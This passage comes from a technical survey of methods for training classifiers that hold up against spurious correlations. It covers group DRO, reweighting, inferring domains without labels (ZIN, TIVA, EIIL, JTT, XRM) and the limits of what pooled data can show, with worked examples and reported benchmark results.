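| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. It helped on Waterbirds, even though the models trained with and without it both classified every training image correctly. Zhai and colleagues' theorem covers only linear or extremely wide models in the limit of endless training, so an ordinary network may still reach a different solution.

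Under strong regularisation, the model can't fit all the training data, so fitting one group better means fitting another worse. On Waterbirds, ERM did poorly on the worst group even in training, with 35.7% accuracy compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Average test accuracy was similar, at 95.7% for ERM and 96.6% for group DRO.

The gap between 21.3% and 84.6% exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because the strong penalty made ERM perform much worse than it did with standard training. In a fairer comparison, where each method used its best settings, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO.

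These results date from 2019. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA by training a newer network in the ordinary way and then retraining its final layer. In *What You See is What You Get* (2022), regularising by adding random noise to the gradients generally worked as well as an ℓ2 penalty or slightly better.

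### Adjusting for group size

Even a regularised model fits small groups better in training than on new data. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\Big\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\},$$

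where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and the developer chooses $C$. The square root comes from standard theoretical bounds on the gap between training and test loss. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives a bound for group DRO itself, in which the scarcest groups are the limiting factor.

The added term does not depend on $\theta$, so it leaves each group's gradient unchanged but can change which group counts as the worst. With $C=2$, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The landbirds therefore count as the worse of these two groups only if their training loss is at least 0.23 higher. In ERM, the same term would add a constant to the objective and have no effect on training.

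The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. If $C$ is too large, the adjustment favours the small groups too much. At $C=4$, the model did better on waterbirds on land but worse on landbirds on land.

### Comparison with reweighting

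A simpler method draws examples from every group equally often and minimises the average loss. This gives rare groups more weight whether or not they are difficult, while group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, whatever their size. Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods using the best settings for each:

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
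| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because fitting the rare group extremely well made the model worse on the others.

If the loss is convex, some fixed group weights work as well as group DRO, but finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Suppose there are two groups and three possible models, whose losses on the groups are 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 0.6 and 0.6. Group DRO chooses the third model because its worst loss is 0.6, while the worst loss of each of the others is 1. Under any fixed weights that sum to 1, the third model has a weighted loss of 0.6 and at least one of the others has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so reweighting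 never chooses the third. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example with a continuous range of models.

### How group DRO discourages a shortcut

Group DRO penalises reliance on a spurious feature in the groups where the feature misleads, but it does not remove the feature from the representation. On Waterbirds, for example, a classifier that uses only the background is wrong on 5% of training images, while one that uses only the bird might be wrong on 10% of the images in every group. The background classifier has the lower average error, but it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Group DRO therefore selects the bird classifier, because its worst-group error is 10% rather than 100%.

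Izmailov and colleagues tested whether group DRO also learns better features than ERM. They trained one network with each method, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. Retraining changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM and from 90.6% to 90.0% for group DRO. The ERM network had therefore learned equally useful features of the birds, and most of group DRO's advantage came from how its final layer weighted them. The results on four other datasets were similar.

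### Groups that hide the shortcut's failures

For group DRO to work, some group must have a high loss when the model relies on the shortcut. The four Waterbirds groups meet this condition because they combine the class with the background. Suppose a developer used the background alone, which would give two groups:

| Group | Images | Wrong if the model reads only the background | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
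| Land background | 3,554 | 56 waterbirds | 1.6% |
| Water background | 1,241 | 184 landbirds | 14.8% |

The worst-group error now appears to be 14.8%, although the classifier is still wrong on every image in both minority groups. A classifier that used only the bird and was wrong 15% of the time in every group would score worse. Reweighting the land and water images does not help, because the link between background and class stays equally strong: in every mixture, waterbirds appear in 1.6% of land images and 85.2% of water images.

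Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in a dataset of about 100,000 tweets, which annotators had labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. A separate classifier had assigned each tweet to one of four varieties of English. The label "abusive" applied to 60% of the tweets in African American English but only 18% of those in White-aligned English, so a model could use dialect as a shortcut. ERM's worst-group accuracy, measured across combinations of dialect and label, was 34.3%. Group DRO raised this to 56.0% when trained on those combinations, but only to 35.2% when trained on groups defined by dialect alone.

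They also divided CelebA into two deliberately misleading groups, one in which every man had dark hair and one in which every woman did. Giving more weight to either group therefore strengthened one shortcut while weakening the other. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 42.9%, close to ERM's 40.1% and far below the 86.1% it reached with the usual four groups.

Their remedy, *group-conditional DRO*, also gives extra weight to the examples with the highest losses inside each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 82.9% on the misleading CelebA groups and to 48.4% on the dialect groups. In both cases, average accuracy was about 7 points lower than with group DRO.

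### Inexact groups

Inexact groups can still work if they keep most of the shortcut's failures together. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without giving the algorithm labels for who was male. They used a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four attributes with no special relevance: glasses, a smile, a double chin and an oval face. Adding hair colour makes six yes-or-no attributes, which define 64 groups.

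The model reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it trained on those groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick was a useful substitute for gender, probably because most of the blond men fell into groups of blond people without lipstick. The extra attributes also split these men into much smaller groups. The experiment made both changes at once, so it does not show which one caused the 7.8-point loss.

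### Wrong group labels

Errors in the attribute labels affect small groups most. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of Waterbirds images, chosen at random, have the wrong background label. The group labelled waterbirds on land then contains $56(1-\varepsilon)$ images that belong there and $1{,}057\,\varepsilon$ that show water.

| Wrong background labels | Correct images in the group | Incorrect images | Share that is correct |
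|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 | 11 | 84% |
| 5% | 53 | 53 | 50% |
| 25% | 42 | 264 | 14% |
| 50% | 28 | 529 | 5% |

The last column is also the background-only classifier's error on this recorded group. At 5% wrong labels, half the examples in the group don't belong there, but the background-only classifier still loses to any bird classifier with an error below 50%. At 25%, the bird classifier needs an error below about 14% to beat it. At 50%, the labels carry no information about the background.

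*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) proposes a safeguard for developers who can cap the number of wrong group labels. Training uses the worst case over all distributions close enough to the recorded group's to be the true one. If half the labels in a group may be wrong, as in the second row, this range is very wide. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) handles missing labels similarly, by training against the worst plausible assignment of unlabelled examples to groups.

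### Probabilistic group membership

Some images do not clearly belong to one group, such as a bird on a shore with both land and water behind it. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let each example belong partly to several groups. They train a classifier on a small set of images with group labels to predict the attribute, here the background, and use its predicted probabilities as group memberships. If the classifier gives a waterbird image a 70% chance of land and a 30% chance of water, 70% of the image's loss counts towards waterbirds on land and 30% towards waterbirds on water.

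Let $Q_{ig}$ be the membership of example $i$ in group $g$, and let $\tilde n_g=\sum_i Q_{ig}$ be the effective size of the group. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\Big\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\Big\}.$$

If every membership is 0 or 1, this is ordinary group DRO with the adjustment for group size.

To isolate the effect of the probabilities, Ghosal and Li also ran group DRO with each image assigned entirely to its most likely group. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

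| Images used to train the attribute classifier | Waterbirds, single group | Waterbirds, probabilities | CelebA, single group | CelebA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 5% of validation set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| None (zero-shot) | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Using probabilities helped by 1 to 3 points in every comparison. With the whole validation set, it worked about as well as group DRO with the true label of every training image, which scored 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. But probabilities can't correct an attribute classifier that is confidently wrong. Such classifiers also require someone to name the attribute in advance, unlike methods that infer groups from a model's mistakes.

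In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) say that many of the methods they compared are hard to use in practice because they need group labels. Manual labelling is often infeasible, and the automated tool they tried worked poorly when the minority groups were very small.

### Changes within a group

Group DRO also assumes that the test data are a mixture of the training groups, so the examples within each group must look the same in training and in use. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, broke this assumption in the smallest group of each of three datasets. In CelebA, none of the blond men wore glasses in the training set, but all of them did in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the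 original data to 59.8%. Part of the drop may reflect harder test images, since glasses cover some of the face.

On Waterbirds, the training images of waterbirds on land showed only waterfowl such as mallards, while the test images showed only seabirds such as gulls. This difference in species probably lowered group DRO's accuracy on the worst group, which was 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the original split with corrected labels. The original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With those errors left in, group DRO scored 90.6% on the original split, so the change of species seemed to raise accuracy slightly.

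Jo and colleagues extend the uncertainty set to cover such changes. During training, they shift each example's features in the direction that increases its loss, by up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so examples from small groups can move further. This raised worst-group accuracy to 72.1% on the altered CelebA and to 93.7% on the altered Waterbirds.

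## What pooled data cannot reveal without domain information

When a dataset has no record of its domains or groups, a developer cannot in general reconstruct one from the inputs and labels, because processes with different invariant features can produce exactly the same pooled data. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *ZIN*.

### Two explanations of one dataset

Their example has a binary label $Y$ and two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In Colored MNIST, $X_1$ is the digit class and $X_2$ the colour. Two processes could have generated the data, each with two domains of equal size:

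- *The digit is invariant.* The digit is a coin toss, and the label copies it with probability 0.75. The colour then copies the label with probability 0.8 in the first domain and 0.9 in the second.
- *The colour is invariant.* The colour is a coin toss, and the label copies it with probability 0.85. The digit then copies the label with probability 0.8 in the first domain and 0.7 in the second.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of each pattern in each domain. For example, both features agree with the label in $0.75\times0.8=60\%$ of the examples in the first process's first domain.

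| Agrees with the label | Digit invariant: domains 1 and 2 | Colour invariant: domains 1 and 2 | Pooled data, either process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 60% and 67.5% | 68% and 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Digit only | 15% and 7.5% | 12% and 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20% and 22.5% | 17% and 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5% and 2.5% | 3% and 4.5% | 3.75% |

The two averages match in every row. Each pattern is also equally common for both labels, so the pooled distributions are identical, and more pooled data would not help tell them apart.

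An algorithm given only inputs and labels must therefore treat the two cases alike. Suppose the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test domain. A classifier that follows the digit is then right 75% of the time if the digit is invariant and 10% of the time if the colour is. A classifier that follows the colour is right 10% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second. Domain labels solve this problem because one can then see which feature's agreement with the label stays constant across domains.

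### Colored MNIST with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues tested this by building a second version of Colored MNIST in which the colour is the invariant feature. They compared ERM and IRM with two methods that do without domain labels. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) guesses the domains with the help of a reference model, and learning from failure (LfF) gives more weight to examples that a first model finds hard. The table gives test accuracy:

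| Method | Domain labels | Digit invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |

On the original dataset, EIIL did as well as IRM with the true domain labels. On the reversed dataset, it did far worse than ERM, so inferring domains can damage a model that would otherwise have worked.

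Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, as it was similar on both datasets for ERM (86.4% and 86.3%), LfF (76.7% and 76.6%) and EIIL (72.5% and 74.0%). Only IRM's accuracy changed much, from 71.4% to 84.9%, because only IRM received information that differed between the datasets.

### The general theorem

The same ambiguity exists for any pooled distribution of this kind. Let $X_v$ be the invariant features, defined here as the direct causes of the label, and $X_s$ the spurious ones. Lin and colleagues prove that another process generates the same distribution of inputs and labels but has a different set of invariant features, which includes some of $X_s$.

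For a single invariant feature, the proof writes the joint distribution in a different order:

$$P(X_v,X_s,Y)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s).$$

Read from left to right, the right-hand side generates the spurious features first, then the label from them, and then the original invariant feature from both. This process reproduces the data exactly, but $X_s$ now causes the label. With several invariant features, the proof swaps one of them for the spurious features and leaves the rest in place.

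The theorem does not make the two processes equally plausible. Someone who knows that annotators labelled the images by looking at the shapes can rule out the second process. But that knowledge comes from outside the data, and any method that succeeds without domain labels needs a substitute for it.

### Where the extra assumption can hide

EIIL and LfF replace domain information with the assumption that the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature. On both versions of Colored MNIST, ERM relies mainly on colour because it is the better predictor in the pooled data, so the assumption holds for the original dataset but not for the reversed one.

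The assumption can also be built into the architecture. A network that receives only grey images will use the digit in both versions, even if nobody intended this as a claim about causes. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) describes a more deliberate case, in which restricting the form of the predictor can make a single domain enough. For instance, a developer who is sure that the label depends linearly on its causes can rule out any set of features with a curved relation to the label.

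Training procedures can also carry domain information. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (2024) studies recovering a matrix from data collected in several domains. Stochastic gradient descent on the pooled data gives a biased answer, but it recovers the invariant part if each batch comes from a single domain. Loading one hospital's file at a time might therefore affect what a model learns, and that effect might disappear when records from different hospitals are shuffled together, even though the loss doesn't use hospital labels in either case.

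Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility result for graph data, such as molecules. They then assume that the same part of the graph, invariant or spurious, is more strongly linked to the label in every domain. They write that this resolves the example of Lin and colleagues, but it does not seem to. Colour is the stronger feature in both domains of both processes (80% and 90% against 75%, or 85% against 80% and 70%), so both processes satisfy the assumption.

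The method did well on artificial graphs. When the invariant part agreed with the label 70% of the time and the spurious part 90%, it reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ERM. It also did well when the invariant part was the stronger predictor. However, no two of the four artificial datasets were identical except for having the invariant and spurious parts swapped, and testing the claim would require comparing such a pair.

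### Learning the division from an auxiliary variable

The remedy in *ZIN* is to use an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which each example was collected. Nobody has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins. A small network $\rho$ takes $z_i$ and gives example $i$ a share in each of $K$ domains, with the shares adding up to 1. A photograph taken in March might belong 90% to the first domain and 10% to the second. The risk in domain $k$ is

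$$R_k(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \rho_k(z_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

and the full objective is

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w\circ\Phi)-R_k(w_k\circ\Phi)\big],$$

where $R$ is the ordinary average loss. Each bracket measures how much a separate classifier $w_k$ for that domain would improve on the shared classifier $w$. The maximisation looks for the division on which the current features seem least stable, and the minimisation looks for features that seem stable even then.

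This is hard to optimise directly, so Lin and colleagues replace the brackets with squared gradients, as in IRMv1. They first train the model on the ordinary loss while training $\rho$ to find the division with the largest penalty. They then fix $\rho$ and train the model with the penalty.

### When the auxiliary variable works

Let $H(Y\mid A)$ be the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any classifier can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $A$. The method needs two conditions:

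1. *The division preserves invariance.* For every $\rho$, $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$. Once the invariant features are known, the auxiliary variable must add nothing about the label.
2. *The division exposes every spurious feature.* For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some $\rho$ satisfies $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$ for a constant $C>0$.

In the example with the invariant digit, suppose $Z$ records the true domain. The digit's loss is 0.562 with or without $Z$, so the first condition holds. The colour's loss falls from 0.423 to 0.413 when the classifier also takes $Z$ as input, so the second holds with $C$ about 0.01. Because $C$ is small, $\lambda$ must exceed about 14 before the digit alone has a lower objective than the colour alone.

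Lin and colleagues prove that, under these two conditions, the objective selects exactly the invariant features for a suitable $\lambda$. Both conditions are necessary. If the first fails, the method drops an invariant feature, and if the second fails, it keeps a spurious one. The proof also assumes that the classifiers are flexible enough, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding a feature never makes a spurious feature's penalty vanish. It covers choosing among given features and undoing a linear mixture of them, but not general neural networks.

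The first condition explains why the division must not be free to place each example wherever it likes. A free division can put every example with $Y=1$ in one domain and every example with $Y=0$ in the other. The domain then reveals the label, so $H(Y\mid\Phi,\rho)=0$ for any features, and the objective becomes

$$H(Y\mid\Phi)+\lambda\,H(Y\mid\Phi)=(1+\lambda)\,H(Y\mid\Phi).$$

This is the ERM loss multiplied by a constant, so the method would choose the colour for any $\lambda$. EIIL also assigns examples individually but avoids this collapse by keeping its reference model fixed. However, its result then depends on what that model learned.

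In a causal diagram, the invariant features must block every path between $Z$ and the label. $Z$ must be neither a direct cause nor an effect of the label, but it must be related to how the spurious features behave. Time and place often meet these conditions.

### Results with time and place

The first test used artificial data in which the invariant feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The spurious feature agreed 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With time as the auxiliary variable, Lin and colleagues obtained 85.4% accuracy in the worst of four test domains. IRM given the true split into halves scored 85.5%, ERM 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

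They tested the conditions themselves with data spread over a map, where the spurious link changed only along the second coordinate:

| Input to the division | Condition that fails | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | none | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | none | 77.2% |
| First coordinate | 2 | 16.8% |
| The features $X$ | 1 | 26.0% |
| The features and the label | 1 | 58.9% |

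ERM scored 16.6%, so supplying the first coordinate was no better than supplying no auxiliary variable. Supplying both coordinates did no harm, which supports Lin and colleagues' advice to include as many auxiliary variables as possible, provided each meets the first condition.

Climate probably doesn't meet this condition in a real task, recognising types of land cover from satellite measurements. The training data came from outside Africa and the test data from Africa. Accuracy in Africa was 66.1% with latitude and longitude as the auxiliary variables, 62.5% with climate and 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score for climate to the information it contains about the land cover itself.

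### TIVA's claim to need no domain information

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents TIVA, a method meant to remove the need to choose $Z$. TIVA searches the input for a part $u(X)$ that is independent of the label and divides the data by that part. For tables, it learns which columns help predict the label and uses the others as $u(X)$. For images, it trains an encoder whose output describes the image but doesn't help a second network predict the label.

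The argument rests on two standard assumptions about causal diagrams. The *Markov* property means that a variable the label does not affect is independent of the label once the label's direct causes are known. *Faithfulness* means that variables are independent only when the diagram implies it, never because two effects cancel. If a column is independent of the label, faithfulness implies that the label does not affect it, and the Markov property then gives the first condition above. The second condition must still be assumed. It requires the input to contain a column that is independent of the label and along which every spurious feature's relation to the label changes.

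Such a column serves as a domain label. Tan and colleagues included time among the inputs in the artificial test, and latitude and longitude in the land-cover test. When they replaced time with random noise, TIVA's worst-domain accuracy on the first artificial dataset fell from 79.6% to 55.0%, slightly below ERM's 57.3%. With TIVA, users do not have to specify which column identifies the domain, but the data must still contain such a column, so TIVA does not contradict the impossibility theorem.

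The proof also has a gap when $u(X)$ combines several features. Take the pooled table from the start of this section, assume that the digit is invariant, and divide the examples by whether the digit and the colour indicate the same label:

| Digit and colour | Share of examples with either label | Digit agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicate the same label | 67.5% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
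| Indicate different labels | 32.5% | 34.6% | 65.4% |

The division is independent of the label, as TIVA requires, but it makes the digit look less stable than the colour. Measured as a fall in cross-entropy loss, the penalty is 0.208 for the digit and 0.068 for the colour. The true domains give the colour a penalty of only 0.010, so a search for the largest penalty would select this misleading division. The label affects the colour and therefore the comparison between digit and colour, yet the comparison is independent of the label. Faithfulness rules out such coincidences, but it is more plausible for separate measured columns than for the output of a trained encoder, which can create them.

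CelebA is a more demanding test, because TIVA received only the images. The task was to recognise smiles in a version of the data where smiling was linked to gender. *ZIN* used seven recorded attributes, such as youth and glasses. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, later reran both methods as baselines for their own:

| Test | Run | ERM | ZIN | TIVA |
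|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst accuracy | original | 47.6% | 67.3% | 60.3% |
| | rerun | 62.1% | 76.2% | 61.6% |
| Land cover, accuracy in Africa | original | 58.3% | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| | rerun | 61.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| House prices, squared error | original | 0.476 | 0.334 | 0.305 |
| | rerun | 0.441 | 0.429 | 0.442 |

The original TIVA figures are for the better of its two versions on each test. For house prices, models were trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on later ones. In the rerun, *ZIN* kept a clear advantage only on CelebA, and TIVA had none. Lai and Wang may have tuned the baselines less carefully than their own method, and they used slightly different inputs for house prices. Still, the gains outside artificial data are less certain than the original papers suggest.

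### What a developer can check

One can test whether a column is independent of the label, though a small sample may not reveal a weak dependence. One can also check whether some features' relation to the label changes with the column's value. But nobody can confirm that this relation changes for *every* spurious feature without knowing which features are spurious, and faithfulness generally cannot be tested from the same data.

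The first *ZIN* condition has the same difficulty, because checking it directly requires knowing $X_v$. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) also uses auxiliary labels, and it states that observational data alone cannot falsify its central assumption about which factors are invariant.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes two partial checks for constructed domains. The first tests whether the features carry at least 0.05 nats of information about the domain; the weakest division in the paper had 0.396. The second compares how much information the domain carries about the label with how much it carries about an ERM model's predictions. A difference near zero is meant to show that the features account for the link between domain and label.

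The second check can pass a bad division, such as the misleading split of Colored MNIST by whether the digit agrees with the label. The domain then reveals nothing about the label or about the predictions of an ERM model that follows the colour. The difference is zero, yet the digit and the domain together determine the label exactly. (The first check would reject this division, because neither feature alone reveals anything about the domain.)

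Even correct domain labels do not help if the spurious features depend on the label in the same way in every domain. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove for a linear model that no amount of data overcomes this. They suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every domain, subtracting the lowest value from the highest, and taking the median over features. On Colored MNIST, when the domains were alike, the median was 0.12 and IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61%. When the domains differed strongly, the median was 0.45 and the accuracy was 84%. If the median is low, they recommend collecting data from more varied domains rather than more data from similar ones.

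## Inferring domains or groups from a model's mistakes

Pooled data alone cannot show which features are invariant, so a method without domain labels needs another assumption. Most commonly, it assumes that an ordinary model's mistakes show where a shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, for example, a model that uses only the background misclassifies exactly the images in the two minority groups.

Methods based on this idea have three steps:

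1. Train a *reference model*, usually by ERM.
2. Use its errors to divide the training data into domains or groups, or to give the examples different weights.
3. Train a second model with IRM, group DRO or weighted ERM.

This approach works only if the reference model relies mainly on the spurious feature. If it relied on a bird's shape instead, it would make its mistakes on unusually shaped birds, and the second model might learn to ignore shape.

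### What the mistakes contain

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples in two equally common classes. An invariant feature always indicates the correct class, and a shortcut does so for all but 50 examples. Annotators also gave the wrong label to 100 examples, chosen at random. On average, 5 of these are among the 50 on which the shortcut fails. A method can only compare predictions with the recorded labels, so the errors of three possible reference models would be:

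| Shortcut | Recorded label | Examples | Errors if the model uses only the shortcut | Errors if it has memorised the data | Errors if it uses only the invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | correct | 855 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| works | wrong | 95 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| fails | correct | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| fails | wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 140 | 0 | 100 |

The shortcut model's errors include 45 of the 50 examples we want, but 68% of its errors are on mislabelled examples. The model that has memorised the data makes no errors, so training the second model would just repeat ERM. The model that uses the invariant feature makes errors only on mislabelled examples.

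The mislabelled examples limit how heavily the shortcut model's errors can be weighted. If each of its 140 errors counts six times, the shortcut matches the recorded label in 51% of the weighted data and the invariant feature in 66%, so the second model does better by using the invariant feature. If each error counts 20 times, the figures fall to 23% and 48%, and the second model can then do best by predicting the opposite of the shortcut. With no label errors, a weight of 20 would have been about right.

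If a shortcut fails on a share $s$ of the examples and, independently, a share $r$ of the labels is wrong, then a model that relies on the shortcut gets more correctly labelled examples wrong than mislabelled ones only when $s>r$. Colored MNIST has 25% label noise but avoids this problem because its colours are assigned using the labels after they have been randomly flipped. The digit therefore agrees with the label in 75% of the examples that a colour model gets wrong.

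### EIIL: the division that most violates invariance

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, keep the reference model $\tilde\Phi$ fixed and search for the domains on which it looks least invariant. Each example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to domain $e$, and the risk in that domain is

$$\tilde R_e(w\cdot\tilde\Phi,\,q)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

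EIIL chooses the probabilities that maximise the size of the gradient of this risk with respect to $w$ at $w=1$. IRMv1 penalises the same gradient, so EIIL looks for the domains on which the reference model would receive the largest penalty. It then trains a new model on those domains.

In the two-feature version of Colored MNIST, with squared loss and $0.7C$ as the reference model, where $C$ is the colour, this search divides the data by whether the colour agrees with the label. An example whose colour agrees with its label contributes −0.42 to the gradient, and one whose colour disagrees contributes 2.38. These contributions cancel over the pooled data, where colour agrees 85% of the time. The gradients within the domains are largest when one domain has all the negative contributions and the other has all the positive ones. With this division, the IRMv1 penalty for $0.7C$ is 5.84, compared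 with 0.039 on the recorded domains. A digit model has no penalty, because the digit is equally reliable in both parts.

Creager and colleagues prove that this division is the most informative one whenever the reference model uses only the spurious feature. Colour then agrees with the label for every example in one domain and for none in the other, and IRM weights the two domains equally, so using colour does not reduce the total risk.

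A faster approximation for large datasets sorts examples into bins by the reference model's confidence and puts the two classes of each bin into different domains. Swapping the classes of a bin between domains doesn't change the score, so the score can't determine which class goes where. The choice still matters, because if every bin sent its positive examples to the same domain, the domain would reveal the label. On CivilComments, the WILDS dataset of online comments, the procedure produced one domain of errors and one of correct predictions.

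| Dataset and measure | Second stage | ERM | EIIL | Same second stage with recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | IRM | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | group DRO | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | group DRO | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

EIIL also raised test accuracy from 31.1% to 78.8% on census data in which the correlations of race and sex with income were reversed at test time. On Waterbirds, it worked better with a reference model that had not finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn easy features such as background colour first.

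The researchers trained without group labels but used them for tuning on CivilComments, where they chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy. On other datasets they reused settings from earlier papers where they could, and for that reason describe the results as optimistic.

### Just Train Twice: more weight on the errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, leave out the search for domains. Their method, JTT, trains a reference model for $T$ passes through the data and collects the training examples it misclassifies in an error set $E$. It then trains a second model to minimise

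$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

In practice, each error appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times in every pass. Stopping the reference model early prevents it from memorising the data and leaving the error set empty. The table gives the chosen settings and the worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | $T$ | $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ | ERM | JTT | Group DRO with group labels |
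|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Liu and colleagues chose all these settings using a validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, JTT's score on Waterbirds was only 62.5%.

Their analysis of the Waterbirds error set helps to explain why the method works. From the rates they report, we can estimate how many images of each group were in it, and how much each group counted after upweighting:

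| Group | Training images | In the error set | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 7,015 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 |

More than half the errors were images of waterbirds on water, even though the background predicts the correct class for these images. Liu and colleagues think this is because waterbirds are the rarer class. In the original training set, 85% of the images with water and 2% of those with land show waterbirds. In the weighted data, the figures are about 67% and 56%, so the background predicts the class much less reliably.

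This balance depends on the waterbirds on water in the error set. Without them, waterbirds would make up about 13% of the weighted images with water and 56% of those with land, which would reverse the shortcut. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing each error with a random image from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular images.

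Keeping the error set fixed matters too. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it from the second model's errors during training, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes through the data and 88.6% with one every 50. Frequent updates probably do worse because examples lose their extra weight as soon as the second model gets them right, and the model can then return to the shortcut.

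### XRM: errors on the other half of the data

EIIL and JTT both need a reference model that stops training at the right time, and finding that time usually takes group labels. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this by using errors on examples that a network did not train on:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves, and train one network on each with the classes weighted equally.
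2. At every step, let each network predict the labels of the other half.
3. Replace an example's training label with this prediction, with a probability that grows with the network's confidence.
4. After training, put an example in the "mistake" domain if either network's prediction differs from its original label, and in the other domain if neither does.

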